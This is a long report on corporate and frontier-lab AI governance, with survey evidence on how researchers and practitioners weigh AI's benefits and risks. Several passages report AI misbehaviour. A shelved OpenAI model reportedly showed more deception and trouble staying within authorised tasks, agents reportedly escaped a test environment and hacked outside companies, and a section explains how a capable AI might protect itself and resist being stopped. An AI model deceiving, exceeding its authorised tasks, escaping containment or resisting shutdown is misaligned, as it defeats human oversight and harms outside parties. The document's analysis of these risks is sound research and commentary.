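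Who is right depends largely on who pays for the damage. Suppose the online shop has built an agent that issues refunds, and a three-week safety review would cost the shop $60,000 in delayed savings. There is a 5 per cent chance that the agent has a fault that would do $2 million of damage, and the review would have an 80 per cent chance of catching it. On average, the review would prevent 0.05 × 0.8 × $2 million = $80,000 of damage. If the shop had to pay for all the damage, the review would be worth its cost. But if customers bore three-quarters of the damage, the review would save the shop only $20,000, and the shop would make more money by skipping it.

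### Four surveys of executives

Four surveys from 2026 asked executives how well their AI controls were keeping up. In September, EY (2026) reported that large US companies were deploying AI faster than they could oversee it. IBM (2026) had reached a similar conclusion in June. The software company OneTrust asked whether governance was holding AI projects back. The research firm Vanson Bourne carried out the largest survey, which Pogorelec (2026) reports in *87% say their AI controls need to work better*.

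| Survey | Who answered | Main finding | What the sponsor sells |
|---|---|---|---|
| EY | 202 senior decision-makers at US public companies worth over $1 billion | 47% said their organisation had bypassed governance to deploy AI faster | Risk consulting and assurance |
| IBM, January to April | 2,000 senior technology executives in 33 geographies | 77% said AI adoption was outpacing governance | AI systems, consulting and governance software |
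| OneTrust, June and July | 1,200 senior business decision-makers in eight markets, at organisations with revenue of at least $100 million | 96% said governance requirements had slowed or complicated at least one AI initiative in the past year | AI governance software |
| Vanson Bourne | 3,600 business decision-makers at companies with revenue above $500 million | 87% said their organisation needed a better way to approve, monitor and control AI | No sponsor named |

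Most details of the first three surveys come from EconoTimes' *AI Governance Reviews Slow Projects as Oversight Struggles to Keep Pace* (2026), which warns that the percentages are not directly comparable. Pogorelec's article on the fourth survey quotes the chief executive of Avanade, a technology consultancy, but does not say who paid for the research.

The surveys' sponsors benefit from reports of different problems. A firm that sells assurance benefits when executives admit that people skip reviews. OneTrust benefits when executives complain that reviews are slow, because it sells a product intended to simplify and automate that work, according to IT Business Net's *OneTrust’s Fall ’26 Release Brings Continuous Governance into Enterprise Workflows* (2026). These interests help explain why the surveys emphasise different problems, though they do not make the answers false.

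Published accounts paraphrase EY's question in several ways. Gonzalez (2026), in *AI leaders fear rapid tech deployment is encouraging staff to bypass governance*, writes that 47 per cent of decision-makers "know" of a bypass to deploy AI faster. The consultant Neely (2026), in *EY AI Risk & Governance Survey*, writes that the bypass happened "at some point" to meet a deadline. Under either wording, a company that skipped one review in an emergency counts the same as one that skips reviews every week.

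OneTrust's question has the same weakness. If a company has 30 AI projects, each with a 10 per cent chance of a delay from governance, the chance that at least one is delayed is 1 − 0.9³⁰, or 96 per cent. If the same company bypassed its process for only 2 per cent of projects, the chance of at least one bypass would be 1 − 0.98³⁰, or 45 per cent, close to EY's figure. The two findings could therefore come from companies where controls rarely delay projects and people usually obey them, or from companies where delays and bypassing are much more common. Even a low rate of bypassing could be serious if it is concentrated in the biggest launches, where deadlines are tightest.

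EY's sample is also small. If the 202 respondents were a random sample, the margin of error on the 47 per cent would be about seven percentage points either way.

### What executives can know about their staff

Executives usually know about a review they waived, but they are much less likely to know that a junior analyst has connected an agent to the sales records. According to Neely, 26 per cent of EY's respondents said they could not detect unauthorised AI agents in their systems, and companies cannot count the reviews that undetected agents skip.

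Similarly, 70 per cent of IBM's respondents said that teams were deploying technology faster than the IT department could track, and two-thirds said they were accountable for AI systems they did not fully control. In the Vanson Bourne survey, 45 per cent believed that their staff used AI output without checking its accuracy or suitability. That figure reflects managers' suspicions, so the share of staff who actually do this could be higher or lower.

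EY's 47 per cent probably understates how many companies have bypassed their process, because it leaves out cases respondents did not know about or did not want to admit. Some respondents may have counted an authorised emergency exception as a bypass, which would inflate the figure.

### How people get around a review

Teams often start bypassing review when it comes too late. If the shop's engineers first show the refund agent to the security team two weeks before the holiday sales, a three-week review cannot finish in time. By then the engineers have built the agent and marketing has announced it. If the security team had seen a one-page design three months earlier, it could have asked for a $100 limit on automatic refunds, which would have taken almost no work to add.

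Few companies seem to involve reviewers that early. Only 17 per cent of OneTrust's respondents said their organisation embeds governance in its AI work by design, as Pogorelec (2026) reports in *Your employees are already using AI tools you never approved*. Others described their approach as reactive and fragmented, or as defined but slow and manual. Governance most often delayed or complicated projects involving agents. Yet 40 per cent of respondents said their organisation was encouraging staff to use agents while still developing the controls.

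Rules can also be too vague to follow. Zapier, which sells software for automating office work, surveyed 200 technical leaders and practitioners for *The ultimate enterprise AI governance report*. Seventy-five per cent of the practitioners agreed that their organisation had clearly documented its expectations, but 69 per cent found them difficult to turn into concrete decisions. For example, an engineer told only that agents must "use customer data responsibly" cannot tell whether the refund agent may read a customer's old complaints, and may guess if a deadline is close.

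Sometimes nobody knows whose permission they need. In the Vanson Bourne survey, 37 per cent said AI had made it unclear who owned a decision. If the shop's lawyers assume the security team will approve the refund agent, and the security team assumes the lawyers already have, the engineers can launch it without anyone having approved or rejected it.

Staff who cannot get an approved tool may use an unapproved one. A third of OneTrust's respondents said employees had turned to unapproved AI because the official options took too long. A healthcare manager in Canada told Vanson Bourne's researchers about uploading company information to a personal AI app despite understanding the risk. The manager asked, "what is the way forward, blocking access doesn’t work".

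A slow control can therefore leave a company with less oversight than a quick one, because it pushes work where the company cannot see it. Vanson Bourne found that 87 per cent of respondents wanted faster authorisation of AI projects, and 91 per cent of those also wanted more effective controls. Pogorelec presents this as people wanting to shorten a process they do not trust. But a company can make authorisation faster and controls more effective at the same time. It could give same-day approval to tools that read only public information, and use the time it saves to review agents that move money.

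Targets that reward releasing a product are harder to fix. Suppose the product manager for the refund agent gets a bonus only if the agent launches before the holiday sales. Waiting three weeks for the review would forfeit the bonus, and skipping the review would have a 95 per cent chance of doing no harm. The manager would therefore not gain from the review even if it benefited the shop as a whole.

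Executives tend to describe bypassing AI governance as something their employees do. In Zapier's *79% of company execs say employees work around their AI governance policies* (2026), 91 per cent of executives said their company had a governance framework, and 79 per cent said employees bypassed the policies. But Human Resources Director's *Shadow AI governance gap is widest among senior leaders, report finds* (2026) reports a survey in which top executives were nearly twice as likely as frontline staff to favour speed over AI security controls. An executive's shortcut can also do more damage, because waiving the review of the refund agent exposes every customer's account, while pasting one contract into an unapproved chatbot exposes only that contract.

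### Whether controls can pay for themselves

Supporters of internal governance argue that good controls need not slow anyone down. Anoop Paudval, who runs information security governance at the newspaper Gulf News, wrote in a November column quoted by EconoTimes that governance could be "the blueprint for adoption rather than the barrier to adoption". On this view, a specialist who joins a project early helps the team avoid redoing work.

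Some surveys link governance to better company performance. IBM reports much better performance at organisations that design control into their AI systems. In a February survey of more than 1,750 senior leaders, the consultancy KPMG also found better results where organisations had built governance into their decisions. Neither result shows that the controls caused the better performance. A well-managed company may have both better controls and higher profits, and a profitable one can more easily afford a governance team. IBM and KPMG also sell help with AI, so they may benefit from reporting this link.

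According to Neely, 92 per cent of organisations in the EY survey that put AI deployments through a formal assurance review found problems, and the reviews changed decisions about deployment. This is the survey's most encouraging result, though also the one that best suits EY, which sells such reviews. It suggests that a review can affect what a company does if people do not skip it.

### What responsible-AI staff and their colleagues describe

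Studies of people who do responsible-AI work give a more mixed picture than the executives do. Nearly all the papers in Deng and colleagues' review of research on industry practitioners mention that organisations support this work less than building and deploying AI. Studies from 2024 and 2025 found more jobs dedicated to responsible AI, but practitioners still described large differences in staffing between their teams and the teams developing AI. Many went beyond their formal roles to keep the work going, which the researchers link to burnout.

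Teams are more likely to bypass review when the reviewer is overloaded, even if everyone means well. If one person reviews the work of 40 engineers, the queue grows, and each week of delay gives a project manager another reason to launch without waiting for an answer. The slow reviews that executives complain about may therefore be partly a result of their own hiring decisions.

*I Don't Think RAI Applies to My Model* (2025) studies developers in an organisation with a well-structured process for responsible AI (RAI), using meeting observations, working sessions and staff interviews. The governance team explained its goals clearly and actively coached people, but developers outside the team largely ignored the assessment templates. One developer would use them only if the organisation made them compulsory. When asked about possible concerns, a data scientist immediately answered that the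 project had none.

These developers had little need to bypass anything, because they could leave the template blank. A survey that asks about bypassing would miss this, and might make an organisation with voluntary controls look better than one with strict rules that people sometimes break. The study covers a single organisation, but its researchers watched people work instead of relying only on what they said, so it is better evidence of everyday behaviour than the executive surveys.

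More coaching might not have helped in that organisation, since the governance team already offered plenty. Making the templates compulsory would get them filled in, but a data scientist who thinks the project has no risks could still write "none" in every box. The researchers instead tell sceptical developers memorable stories about the harm that systems like theirs can do. That could improve the answers, but it does not give the governance team power over a manager with a deadline.

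*Ethics Suppression in AI Development* (2026) compares four organisations under competitive pressure. All four had clear commitments to responsible AI and established governance structures, and none openly dismissed the principles. But ethics staff had limited authority to change important decisions when the pressure to deploy was high. The study describes the suppression as indirect, through incentives, priorities and the distribution of authority. Four cases cannot show how common this is, but this account fits the interviews and surveys better than the idea that companies adopt policies they intend to ignore.

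### The model that OpenAI shelved

Frontier labs are a harder test of internal governance. A lab that delays a model can lose customers to rivals within weeks, while much of the damage from a dangerous model would fall on people outside the company. Outsiders also depend heavily on the lab's own safety staff to find dangers before release.

In September 2026, OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which was due in October, because of its own tests, Reuters reported in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026). Saachi Jain, OpenAI's safety chief, said the model fell short of company standards in alignment tests. The Wall Street Journal reported that the problems included more deception and trouble staying within authorised tasks.

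This is stronger evidence than an executive's answer to a survey, because the company gave up something valuable. Anthropic made a comparable choice when it delayed training its next model to improve security and alignment. Supporters of internal governance can fairly cite both decisions, since no law required either one.

OpenAI's commercial interests may have favoured the same course, however. Customers do not want an agent that deceives them or takes actions they never authorised, and the company had disclosed two months earlier that its agents had hacked outside companies. A harder test of the company's governance would be a model that pleased customers but put other people at risk, for example by helping a few users plan attacks.

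In November, OpenAI released a later model, GPT-6.2 Astra, and wrote in *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) that stricter requirements were slowing its releases. The short gap between the two models could mean that researchers solved the problem quickly, or that the company accepted a weaker result the second time. Outsiders could tell which happened by comparing both models' results on the same tests against a pass mark that OpenAI had set in advance.

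### Dismissals and resignations at the labs

On 9 October, less than two weeks after the news about GPT-6.1 Astra, OpenAI announced that it had dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. The Associated Press reported both sides in *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026). OpenAI called the matter a "breach of trust" and said an investigation had found that the three broke its policies on handling sensitive information. It said the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out".

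The researchers dispute this and accuse the company of putting its own interests before safety. Korbak reported being told that the problem was how Korbak had communicated with METR, an outside organisation that evaluates AI models, and said that talking to METR was part of the job. In a letter, the three wrote that they feared what the company had said about the dismissals had discouraged people from disagreeing openly about safety.

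Each side could be partly right, because a researcher can break a confidentiality rule while raising a serious concern, and a company can enforce a real rule more strictly against critics than against others. Judging the dispute would require seeing the policy, the messages to METR and records of how OpenAI had treated similar breaches.

The dismissals could have weakened OpenAI's own oversight even if the company had a valid reason for them. A researcher at the company who does not know exactly what the three did wrong cannot be sure which conversations with an evaluator are safe, and may decide to say less.

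The shelved model and the dismissals are also compatible. A company may be willing to act on bad test results and still want to control what its staff tell outsiders about them. This would be awkward for supporters of internal governance, because the public would learn of a serious problem only when the company chose to disclose it.

Other staff left by choice. Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September, warning that AI could cause human extinction and that neither Anthropic nor OpenAI was acting responsibly, according to the Center for AI Safety's newsletter *AISN #81* (2026). Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, personally estimated the risk of extinction within a decade at more than 10 per cent, but considered current models low-risk. His estimate supports Coxon's view that the danger is serious, but doesn't establish whether Anthropic is handling it responsibly.

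By early October, David Robinson, who had led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports, had also quit. *OpenAI Safety Report Leader Resigns* (2026), from Digital Market Reports, reports that Robinson called the company's culture "broken". OpenAI replied that it was strengthening its controls and that it slows down when needed. The shelved model supports the claim that it slows down, but a company that delayed one release could still discourage objections elsewhere.

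These employees gave up well-paid jobs to make their point, so their warnings deserve to be taken seriously. Robinson's deserves particular attention because someone who writes safety reports sees how a company turns its test results into public statements. But outsiders hear mostly from people who lost an argument and left. Employees who persuaded their managers to delay a model usually stay, and may not be free to talk about it. A resignation is most useful as evidence when the employee names the decision, the objection to it and the person who overruled that objection, but it also leaves the company with one fewer person to object next time.

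### How to tell working governance from paper governance

Ninety-eight per cent of EY's respondents said their organisation had a formal AI governance policy, so having one barely helps to distinguish good governance from bad. Records of what happened when a control slowed work are much more useful.

A company could start by recording each project that its reviewers refused, delayed or changed, what the company lost as a result, and whether anyone overruled the reviewers. The losses matter because a committee can easily build up many refusals by rejecting projects nobody cared about. Neely suggests asking when a review last changed a deployment decision, and regards "never" as a sign that the process is untested.

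The same record should include emergency exceptions. If criminals are draining customers' accounts, the shop may need a new fraud-detection agent within hours. A written exception that names its approver and expires after a week is safer than a secret bypass, because somebody can check the agent afterwards. The normal review still governs most of the company's work if 2 launches in 100 use the exception, but it has become optional if 40 do.

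Companies also need to test whether they can stop a system, since most respondents to the ISACA poll did not know how long it would take. An unannounced drill on a busy day would show whether the person with the authority to stop it can do so, and is willing to while orders are coming in. Few organisations seemed ready for such a drill in a second survey, which EY (2026) published in December. EconoTimes' *EY Survey Links Connected AI Controls With Reported Savings* (2026) reports that 41 per cent of 1,754 business and government leaders let agents make or approve material decisions. Only 6 per cent had monitoring, detection and recovery across most or all of their agents. Even if all of that 6 per cent were among the 41 per cent, at least 35 per cent of respondents would be letting agents make or approve such decisions without that coverage.

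Staff who object need protection. A lab could publish the rules on what its researchers may tell an outside evaluator, and let someone independent of management review any plan to dismiss a researcher who has raised a safety concern. If OpenAI had done both before October, outsiders could judge its dispute with the three researchers much better. Labs would still need confidentiality rules, because a leaked description of a model's weaknesses could help attackers.

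Outside evaluators can check all of this if they can see the refusals, exceptions and objections, and can speak to staff without a manager present. Their access matters most when the company least wants to grant it, for example when they ask to examine a model it hopes to release the following week. Anthropic has offered to admit evaluators voluntarily, which gives supporters of internal governance a good example. But a company that admits evaluators voluntarily can also remove them, so only a contract or a law that prevents this would secure their access when it slows the company's work.

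## How practitioners weigh AI's benefits against ethical concerns

Practitioners can compare AI's benefits and harms in different ways. They can add up the gains and harms and choose the option with the best total, insist on certain minimum safeguards before counting any benefit, or rule out some uses of AI altogether, however useful. Two people can therefore agree on what a safety review would cost and what harm it might prevent, and still disagree about whether to hold it. Most surveys ask practitioners only whether the benefits or the risks are greater, although the method of comparison can determine what they decide.

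### One hiring tool, judged in three ways

In an invented example, an online shop receives 2,000 applications a year for warehouse jobs, and its staff spend ten minutes reading each one. The applicants include 200 men and 200 women who could do the job well, but the staff are hurried and shortlist only 60 per cent of them. An AI tool trained on the shop's past hiring would save most of the reading time, but it favours men. An engineer could adjust the tool to narrow the gap between men and women.

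| Who makes the shortlist | Good male candidates shortlisted | Good female candidates shortlisted | Total | Staff hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Staff | 120 of 200 | 120 of 200 | 240 | 333 |
| The tool as built | 160 of 200 | 100 of 200 | 260 | 80 |
| The tool after adjustment | 130 of 200 | 124 of 200 | 254 | 80 |

Someone who adds up gains and harms would choose the tool as built, because 20 women lose a place on the shortlist but 40 men gain one and the staff save 253 hours. They would reject it only if they gave each place lost to discrimination more than twice the weight of each place gained, and even more weight once they counted the saved hours. Nobody can measure the right weight, so two careful people can reach opposite conclusions from the same figures.

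As a minimum safeguard, the shop might require that good female candidates reach the shortlist at least 90 per cent as often as good male ones. The tool as built reaches only 62.5 per cent (50 ÷ 80), and saving time can't make up for that. After adjustment it reaches 95 per cent (62 ÷ 65), so the shop can then consider its benefits. The adjusted tool shortlists six fewer good candidates than the tool as built, but both men and women do better than when staff read everything.

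The safeguard is hard to choose and test. The 90 per cent figure is arbitrary, and a tool that treats women fairly may still reject older or disabled applicants. The shop also can't estimate how many good candidates the tool has rejected unless someone reads a sample of the rejected applications.

Finally, someone might hold that software should never decide who gets considered for a job, because applicants deserve a person's judgement. Refusing even the adjusted tool would leave 14 more good candidates unnoticed each year, four of them women. An advantage of a ban is that nobody can weaken it by choosing an easier test when a deadline is close. A ban is most convincing when the use itself is the problem, as the Google and OpenAI employees argued about domestic mass surveillance. It is less convincing for shortlisting, because the staff who would replace the tool also make mistakes and may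 also discriminate. For this tool, a minimum safeguard seems best, as long as somebody keeps testing it.

### What 4,260 AI researchers thought in 2024

The largest survey of how AI researchers see benefits and risks comes from University College London (UCL). In *What are AI researchers worried about?*, O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues (2026) analyse 4,260 responses collected between 20 June and 22 July 2024. They found respondents through papers on arXiv, a website where researchers post their work, often before a journal has accepted it. Some 77 per cent of respondents worked in universities or research organisations and 23 per cent in industry or government. They came from 92 countries, although the survey was available only in English.

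O'Donovan and colleagues emailed 99,516 authors. They report a response rate of 7.6 per cent, but that matches the 7,595 people who started the survey. Only 5,318 (5.3 per cent) finished it, and the analysis includes 4.3 per cent of those invited. People with strong views about AI's effects on society may have been more willing to answer, and the team acknowledges that some self-selection is likely.

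The respondents were mostly optimistic. According to Tech Brew's *AI researchers are split on how AI will impact society*, 54 per cent saw more benefits than risks, 33 per cent thought the two were about equal, and 9 per cent saw more risks. O'Donovan and colleagues compare them with members of the UK public, who had answered similar questions for the Office for National Statistics in 2023:

| View | AI researchers | UK public |
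|---|---|---|
| Benefits outweigh or equal risks | 87% | 57% |
| Risks outweigh benefits | 9% | 28% |
| AI could not have a positive impact on people's lives | under 1% | 36% |

The comparison is rough because one survey was international and the other national. But researchers based in Britain did not differ substantially from the rest, so nationality probably does not explain the gap.

Respondents could choose several benefits and harms from a list. These were the researchers' most common choices:

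| Benefit | Share | Harm | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Better access to education | 75% | Misinformation and fake news | 77% |
| Making jobs easier | 72% | Use of personal data without consent | 65% |
| Better access to healthcare | 57% | More cybercrime | 59% |
| Easier household tasks | 55% | Less social interaction | 47% |

The public chose the same top three harms as researchers. Its fourth was worse customer service, which people who use helpline chatbots may notice more than the people who design them. Researchers therefore differ from the public mainly in how much good they expect from AI. They may know about uses the public has not heard of, or they may be inclined to think well of a technology they have devoted their careers to.

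A researcher can believe that AI's benefits outweigh its risks and still insist on safeguards. Only a quarter of the UCL respondents would let companies train AI on any publicly available text and images. About two-thirds wanted companies either to get creators' explicit permission or to let them opt out. Many of this group must also have thought that AI's benefits at least matched its risks, so they did not think those benefits removed the need for consent.

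### What it means that 3 per cent named existential risk

O'Donovan and colleagues also asked, "What one thing most worries you about AI?" They sorted 3,718 written answers into 51 categories by hand, giving some answers two or three categories. No worry dominated:

| Worry | Share of answers |
|---|---|
| Malicious use | 10.6% |
| Misuse | 9.9% |
| Misinformation | 8.8% |
| Impact on jobs | 7.1% |
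| Bias | 4.5% |
| Privacy | 4.0% |
| Alignment and control | 4.0% |
| Concentration of power | 3.9% |
| Existential risk | 3.4% |
| Lack of human oversight in decisions | 1.9% |
| Nothing | 1.4% |

Existential risk here means the risk that advanced AI could cause catastrophic or irreversible harm, such as human extinction. O'Donovan and colleagues read the 3 per cent as a correction to a public debate dominated by a few powerful people. They conclude that researchers mostly see AI as a "normal" technology and worry about how people use it. They want policymakers to address harms that already clearly concern the public rather than speculate about future ones. Ananya Karanam, who sorted most of the answers, makes the same argument in *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?*, subtitled "Our survey suggests not".

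The answers show that extinction was not the main worry for most of these researchers in 2024, but not how likely they thought it was. A researcher who thought AI had a 5 per cent chance of causing extinction could still have named misinformation, which they could already see, while also wanting safeguards against extinction.

The figure also depends on how the team drew its categories. Karanam notes that more people worried about controlling or aligning advanced AI than about existential risk, which the table lists separately. Adding these two categories to three smaller ones, for advanced AI, unspecified safety fears and human disempowerment, gives at most 12 per cent, and less if some answers fell into more than one. The team did combine four categories of harmful or careless use, which together appeared in nearly 25 per cent of answers. Even at 12 per cent, worries about losing control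 were about half as common as worries about use.

Some respondents who worried about malicious use may also have been worried about catastrophe. Karanam found that few respondents described the misuse they had in mind. Someone who wrote "bad actors" might have been thinking of fake reviews or of a virus designed to kill millions, and either would count as malicious use.

The academic sample could also matter, because staff at frontier labs see models before anyone else. Karanam reports that the 3 per cent figure was consistent across academia and industry. This weakens the objection but does not remove it, because "industry" includes any company whose staff publish papers on AI, and the survey has no separate figure for frontier labs.

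Respondents' expectations of AI made a larger difference. About half agreed that artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most tasks at least as well as people, is inevitable. Of these, 5 per cent worried most about existential risk or alignment, compared with 1 per cent of those who disagreed. Those who disagreed were much more likely to worry about hype.

Such expectations may have changed a lot since the researchers were surveyed in 2024. As Tech Brew points out, they responded before reasoning models arrived, which work through a problem before answering. They also responded two years before AI agents escaped a test environment at OpenAI and hacked outside companies.

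### The case for taking extinction more seriously

*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, 2025) reports a 2023 survey of 2,778 AI researchers. Depending on the wording of the question, between 38 and 51 per cent of respondents saw at least a 10 per cent chance that advanced AI would lead to an outcome as bad as human extinction.

O'Donovan and colleagues object that such questions treat researchers as if they had special knowledge of the future, and that a single number hides their uncertainty. They also note that the organisation behind the survey focuses on existential risk. Their first objection is a good reason not to use the answers as forecasts, but the answers still show that many researchers were unwilling to dismiss the danger. The two surveys are compatible because people can take a risk seriously without it being their greatest worry.

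Vincent Conitzer and Stuart Russell explain the reasoning behind the fear in a chapter they led for a report by the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI, 2025). People find it hard to specify exactly what they want, as King Midas did when he wished that everything he touched would turn to gold. A very capable AI system could therefore pursue a goal its makers didn't intend. Almost any goal also gives a system reason to protect itself and acquire resources, so people might be unable to stop it.

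Conitzer and Russell also suggest why academics rarely mention extinction. AI research went through several "winters", when funding and interest collapsed after researchers had promised too much, and researchers learned to avoid speculating about the future. If they are right, professional habit explains some of the silence about extinction in a mostly academic survey. They also argue that researchers need not choose between present and future harms, and point out that people who worry about each have long campaigned together against autonomous weapons.

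How much a small chance of extinction matters depends on how someone weighs AI's benefits against its risks. For someone who adds up gains and harms, a 1 per cent chance of killing eight billion people is as bad as 80 million certain deaths, which would outweigh almost any benefit. That result depends on the 1 per cent estimate, which nobody can check. Someone who requires minimum safeguards does not need an exact probability. They can demand that a lab show it can control a model before releasing it, much as a city requires exits in every theatre without calculating each one's odds of a fire.

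### Scientists who expect both great benefits and great harms

For the dissertation *Scientists' Perspectives on the Social Impacts and Regulations of Artificial Intelligence* (2022), Luye Bao surveyed 2,352 US-based scientists who had published on AI. Respondents rated how likely AI was to have each of ten effects, such as improving people's health or worsening inequality. Bao then used a statistical method to group people with similar patterns of answers. This separated those who expected little benefit or risk from those who expected a lot of both, whereas a single question about whether benefits outweigh risks would group them together.

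O'Donovan and colleagues quote the results that Bao and two co-authors published in 2025:

| Group | AI scientists | Public |
|---|---|---|
| Ambivalent: high risks and high benefits | 40.9% | 21.2% |
| Ambiguous: moderate risks and benefits | 28.8% | 45.9% |
| Positive: high benefits and low risks | 20.6% | 4.4% |
| Sceptical: high risks and low benefits | 9.5% | 25.3% |
| Indifferent: low risks and benefits | 0.2% | 3.1% |

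The largest group of scientists expects AI to do a great deal of good and a great deal of harm, even though people often judge both the benefits and the risks of a technology by their general feeling about it. PsyPost's *Experts and the public have radically different visions of an automated future* describes a different study in which both AI experts and the public tended to see the most beneficial uses as the least risky. If liking a use raises someone's estimate of its benefits and lowers their estimate of its harms, weighing the two gives a more confident answer than the evidence supports.

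The sizes of Bao's groups depend on statistical choices. The dissertation used the same survey and also put 41 per cent of scientists in the ambivalent group, but it put 21 per cent in the sceptical group, more than twice the later figure. The survey took place in March and April 2022, before ChatGPT was released, but its results show the same pattern as the UCL survey. Scientists rated the risks about the same as a US public sample had in 2020, but rated every benefit as more likely.

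O'Donovan and colleagues quote the AAAI report's finding that 77 per cent of respondents put designing AI systems with an acceptable risk-benefit profile ahead of directly pursuing AGI, while 23 per cent preferred to pursue AGI directly. The report draws on a survey of 475 people, of whom 67 per cent gave academia as their main affiliation and 19 per cent worked in corporate research.

This may be weaker support for caution than it appears. In the same survey, 76 per cent thought that scaling up current approaches was unlikely to produce AGI, and it is easy to give lower priority to something that seems far away. "Acceptable" is also vague. One respondent might have taken it to mean that the total benefits exceed the total harms, and another that no group of people faces more than a certain level of risk. These two respondents would have given the same answer in the survey but disagreed about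 whether the hiring tool was acceptable.

In the AAAI survey, 74 per cent of those who answered the questions on ethics and safety supported education as a key strategy, 72 per cent supported technical research and 61 per cent supported regulation. Respondents chose which topics to answer questions about, and these percentages are consistent with a group of about 160 people, so they come mostly from those who already cared about the subject.

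Experts on the most advanced AI have shown much broader agreement on minimum safeguards. *Towards Best Practices in AGI Safety and Governance* surveyed 51 experts from labs, universities and civil society in 2023. Ninety-eight per cent agreed that labs should assess risks before deployment, test for dangerous capabilities and let third parties audit their models. However, their agreement on testing does not settle which results should stop a release, which is harder to agree on.

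### How engineers reason about a trade-off at work

Surveys about AI in general leave out the details that engineers face in a particular product. *From Values to Frameworks* (Roberts and Zarrin, 2025) reports half-hour interviews with 11 people who develop, market or sell AI agents. Each participant worked through three invented manufacturing dilemmas that became more serious in stages. In one, an agent schedules workers' shifts. Participants considered whether it should influence important decisions, what to do if its schedules were worse for some groups, and how to respond to allegations of discrimination.

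Roberts and Zarrin had expected people to weigh values such as privacy, fairness and performance against each other. Most rarely did so, and talked instead about the law, company policy or business. The researchers sorted their reasoning into three kinds:

- **Customer-centred** reasoning leaves most ethical choices to the customer, as long as the product is legal. One software engineer asked, "If I use OneNote to map a robbery is it OneNote's fault?"
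- **Design-centred** reasoning looks for technical safeguards and human review. Another engineer said that an agent can make suggestions, but "it needs to be a human being that makes the final decision".
- **Ethics-centred** reasoning appeals to fairness or the good of society, even where the law is silent. A product manager said, "It doesn't need to be illegal to be wrong."

Most participants relied mainly on one kind of reasoning but did not use it every time. For example, an engineering manager whose words illustrate design-centred reasoning was mostly customer-centred overall. The study had only 11 participants and used imaginary cases, so it cannot show how common each kind of reasoning is, or what any participant would do if an objection might cost the company a sale.

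These differences would affect how engineers handle the hiring tool. A customer-centred engineer would let the shop decide whether to accept the gap between men and women. That respects the shop's knowledge of its own business, but the shop may never find out about the gap, which the tool's maker can test for. A design-centred engineer might add a manager who makes the final choice from the shortlist, but this would not help women the tool had already rejected, because the manager would never see their applications. An ethics-centred engineer would be more likely to object to the gap itself. Discussing the shift schedules, an applied scientist in the study said that a correlation with gender, parental status or age "shows that it is unfair".

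Practitioners may also weigh the same concerns differently from the public. Roberts and Zarrin describe an earlier survey in which AI practitioners were more likely to prioritize fairness, inclusiveness and dignity, while the US public put more emphasis on safety, privacy and performance. The practitioners also tended to rate such values as less important overall. An engineering team that judges a product only by its own priorities could therefore overlook something its users care about more.

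### What power an engineer has to act on a concern

Engineers who notice an ethical problem do not always have the power to fix it. *Who Speaks for Ethics?* (2025), a survey of 217 software practitioners in several countries, reports that practitioners often depend on individual initiative to deal with ethical concerns. It describes this as unsustainable without support from the organisation. If an engineer tests a hiring tool for bias in their spare time, the tests may end when that engineer changes jobs.

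*An Empirical Study on Decision-Making Aspects in Responsible Software Engineering for AI* (2025) combines interviews with seven practitioners and a survey of 51. It finds that personal values and awareness of AI's effects on society influence engineers' decisions, and that practical guidance for AI projects is scarce. Without such guidance, whether anyone questions a hiring tool may depend on which engineer works on it.

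Ethics training could help, but few practitioners seem to receive it. *Beyond the Algorithm* (2026) describes a 2023 survey of AI engineers and lawmakers in 20 countries. Respondents widely recognised transparency, accountability and privacy as core principles, but few practitioners had any formal education in ethics. One respondent to the AAAI survey complained that their students graduate and "do exactly the opposite of what the world needs right now".

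Even a well-trained engineer can lose the argument if the company just adds up gains and harms. A manager can answer each concern about the hiring tool with a larger estimate of the savings, and the manager usually controls the estimates. An engineer is in a stronger position if the company has already agreed that a gap of more than 10 per cent stops the launch. Reporting a failed test takes less courage than telling a manager that the product is wrong, though someone still needs the authority to enforce the result.

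Two-thirds of the UCL respondents agreed that the people who create AI systems should be held responsible for the systems' real-world effects. That view is more demanding than the one held by the engineer who compared AI to OneNote. An engineer who found the gap, reported it and had no power to stop the launch would not be responsible under Sterz and colleagues' conditions.

### How far the weighing explains views on governance

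The evidence only partly supports the idea that people who see the most benefit in AI want the fewest rules, as they would if their views on regulation depended only on how they weighed AI's benefits against ethical concerns.

*What governs attitudes toward artificial intelligence adoption and governance?* (O'Shaughnessy, Schiff and colleagues, 2022) compared 3,524 US adults with 425 students on an online master's programme in 2021. Most of the students worked in computing, though only 12 per cent worked directly in AI. On five-point scales, the students scored 0.82 points higher than the public on whether AI would benefit society, and 1.17 points higher on whether people should use it. But the two groups' support for government regulation differed by only 0.02 points.

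Among the public, perceived benefit predicted support for using AI but not views on governing it. O'Shaughnessy and colleagues had too few students to repeat this analysis with them, so it is uncertain whether this holds for practitioners. The students' support varied much more between uses than the public's. They overwhelmingly supported AI for medical diagnosis and self-driving cars but were wary of it in autonomous weapons and predictive policing. Someone with these views might want light rules for one product and a ban on another, and an average opinion about AI would hide that difference.

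Bao's dissertation allows a closer comparison, because the groups differ in useful ways. Ambivalent and supportive scientists expected similar benefits, but the ambivalent ones saw more risk. Ambivalent and sceptical scientists saw similar risks, but the sceptical ones expected less benefit. On the first three statements, 1 is the least agreement and 5 the most:

| Statement | Supportive | Ambivalent | Sceptical |
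|---|---|---|---|
| Advancing AI quickly matters more than protecting society from its unknown risks | 2.70 | 2.29 | 1.83 |
| Existing rules for AI applications are sufficient | 2.60 | 2.19 | 1.87 |
| Regulating AI may significantly slow important scientific progress | 3.35 | 3.32 | 2.95 |
| Citizens should have a say in developing the rules | 71% | 78% | 82% |

Scientists who saw more risk in AI, or expected less benefit from it, were less satisfied with existing rules. How they weighed benefits against risks therefore seems to affect their views on regulation, though politics may explain some of the difference, since the sceptical group was also more liberal. Even the supportive group leaned towards thinking existing rules were insufficient. The ambivalent scientists thought regulation might slow science about as much as the supportive ones did, but were less satisfied with the rules, so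 they seem to have thought stronger rules were worth some lost progress.

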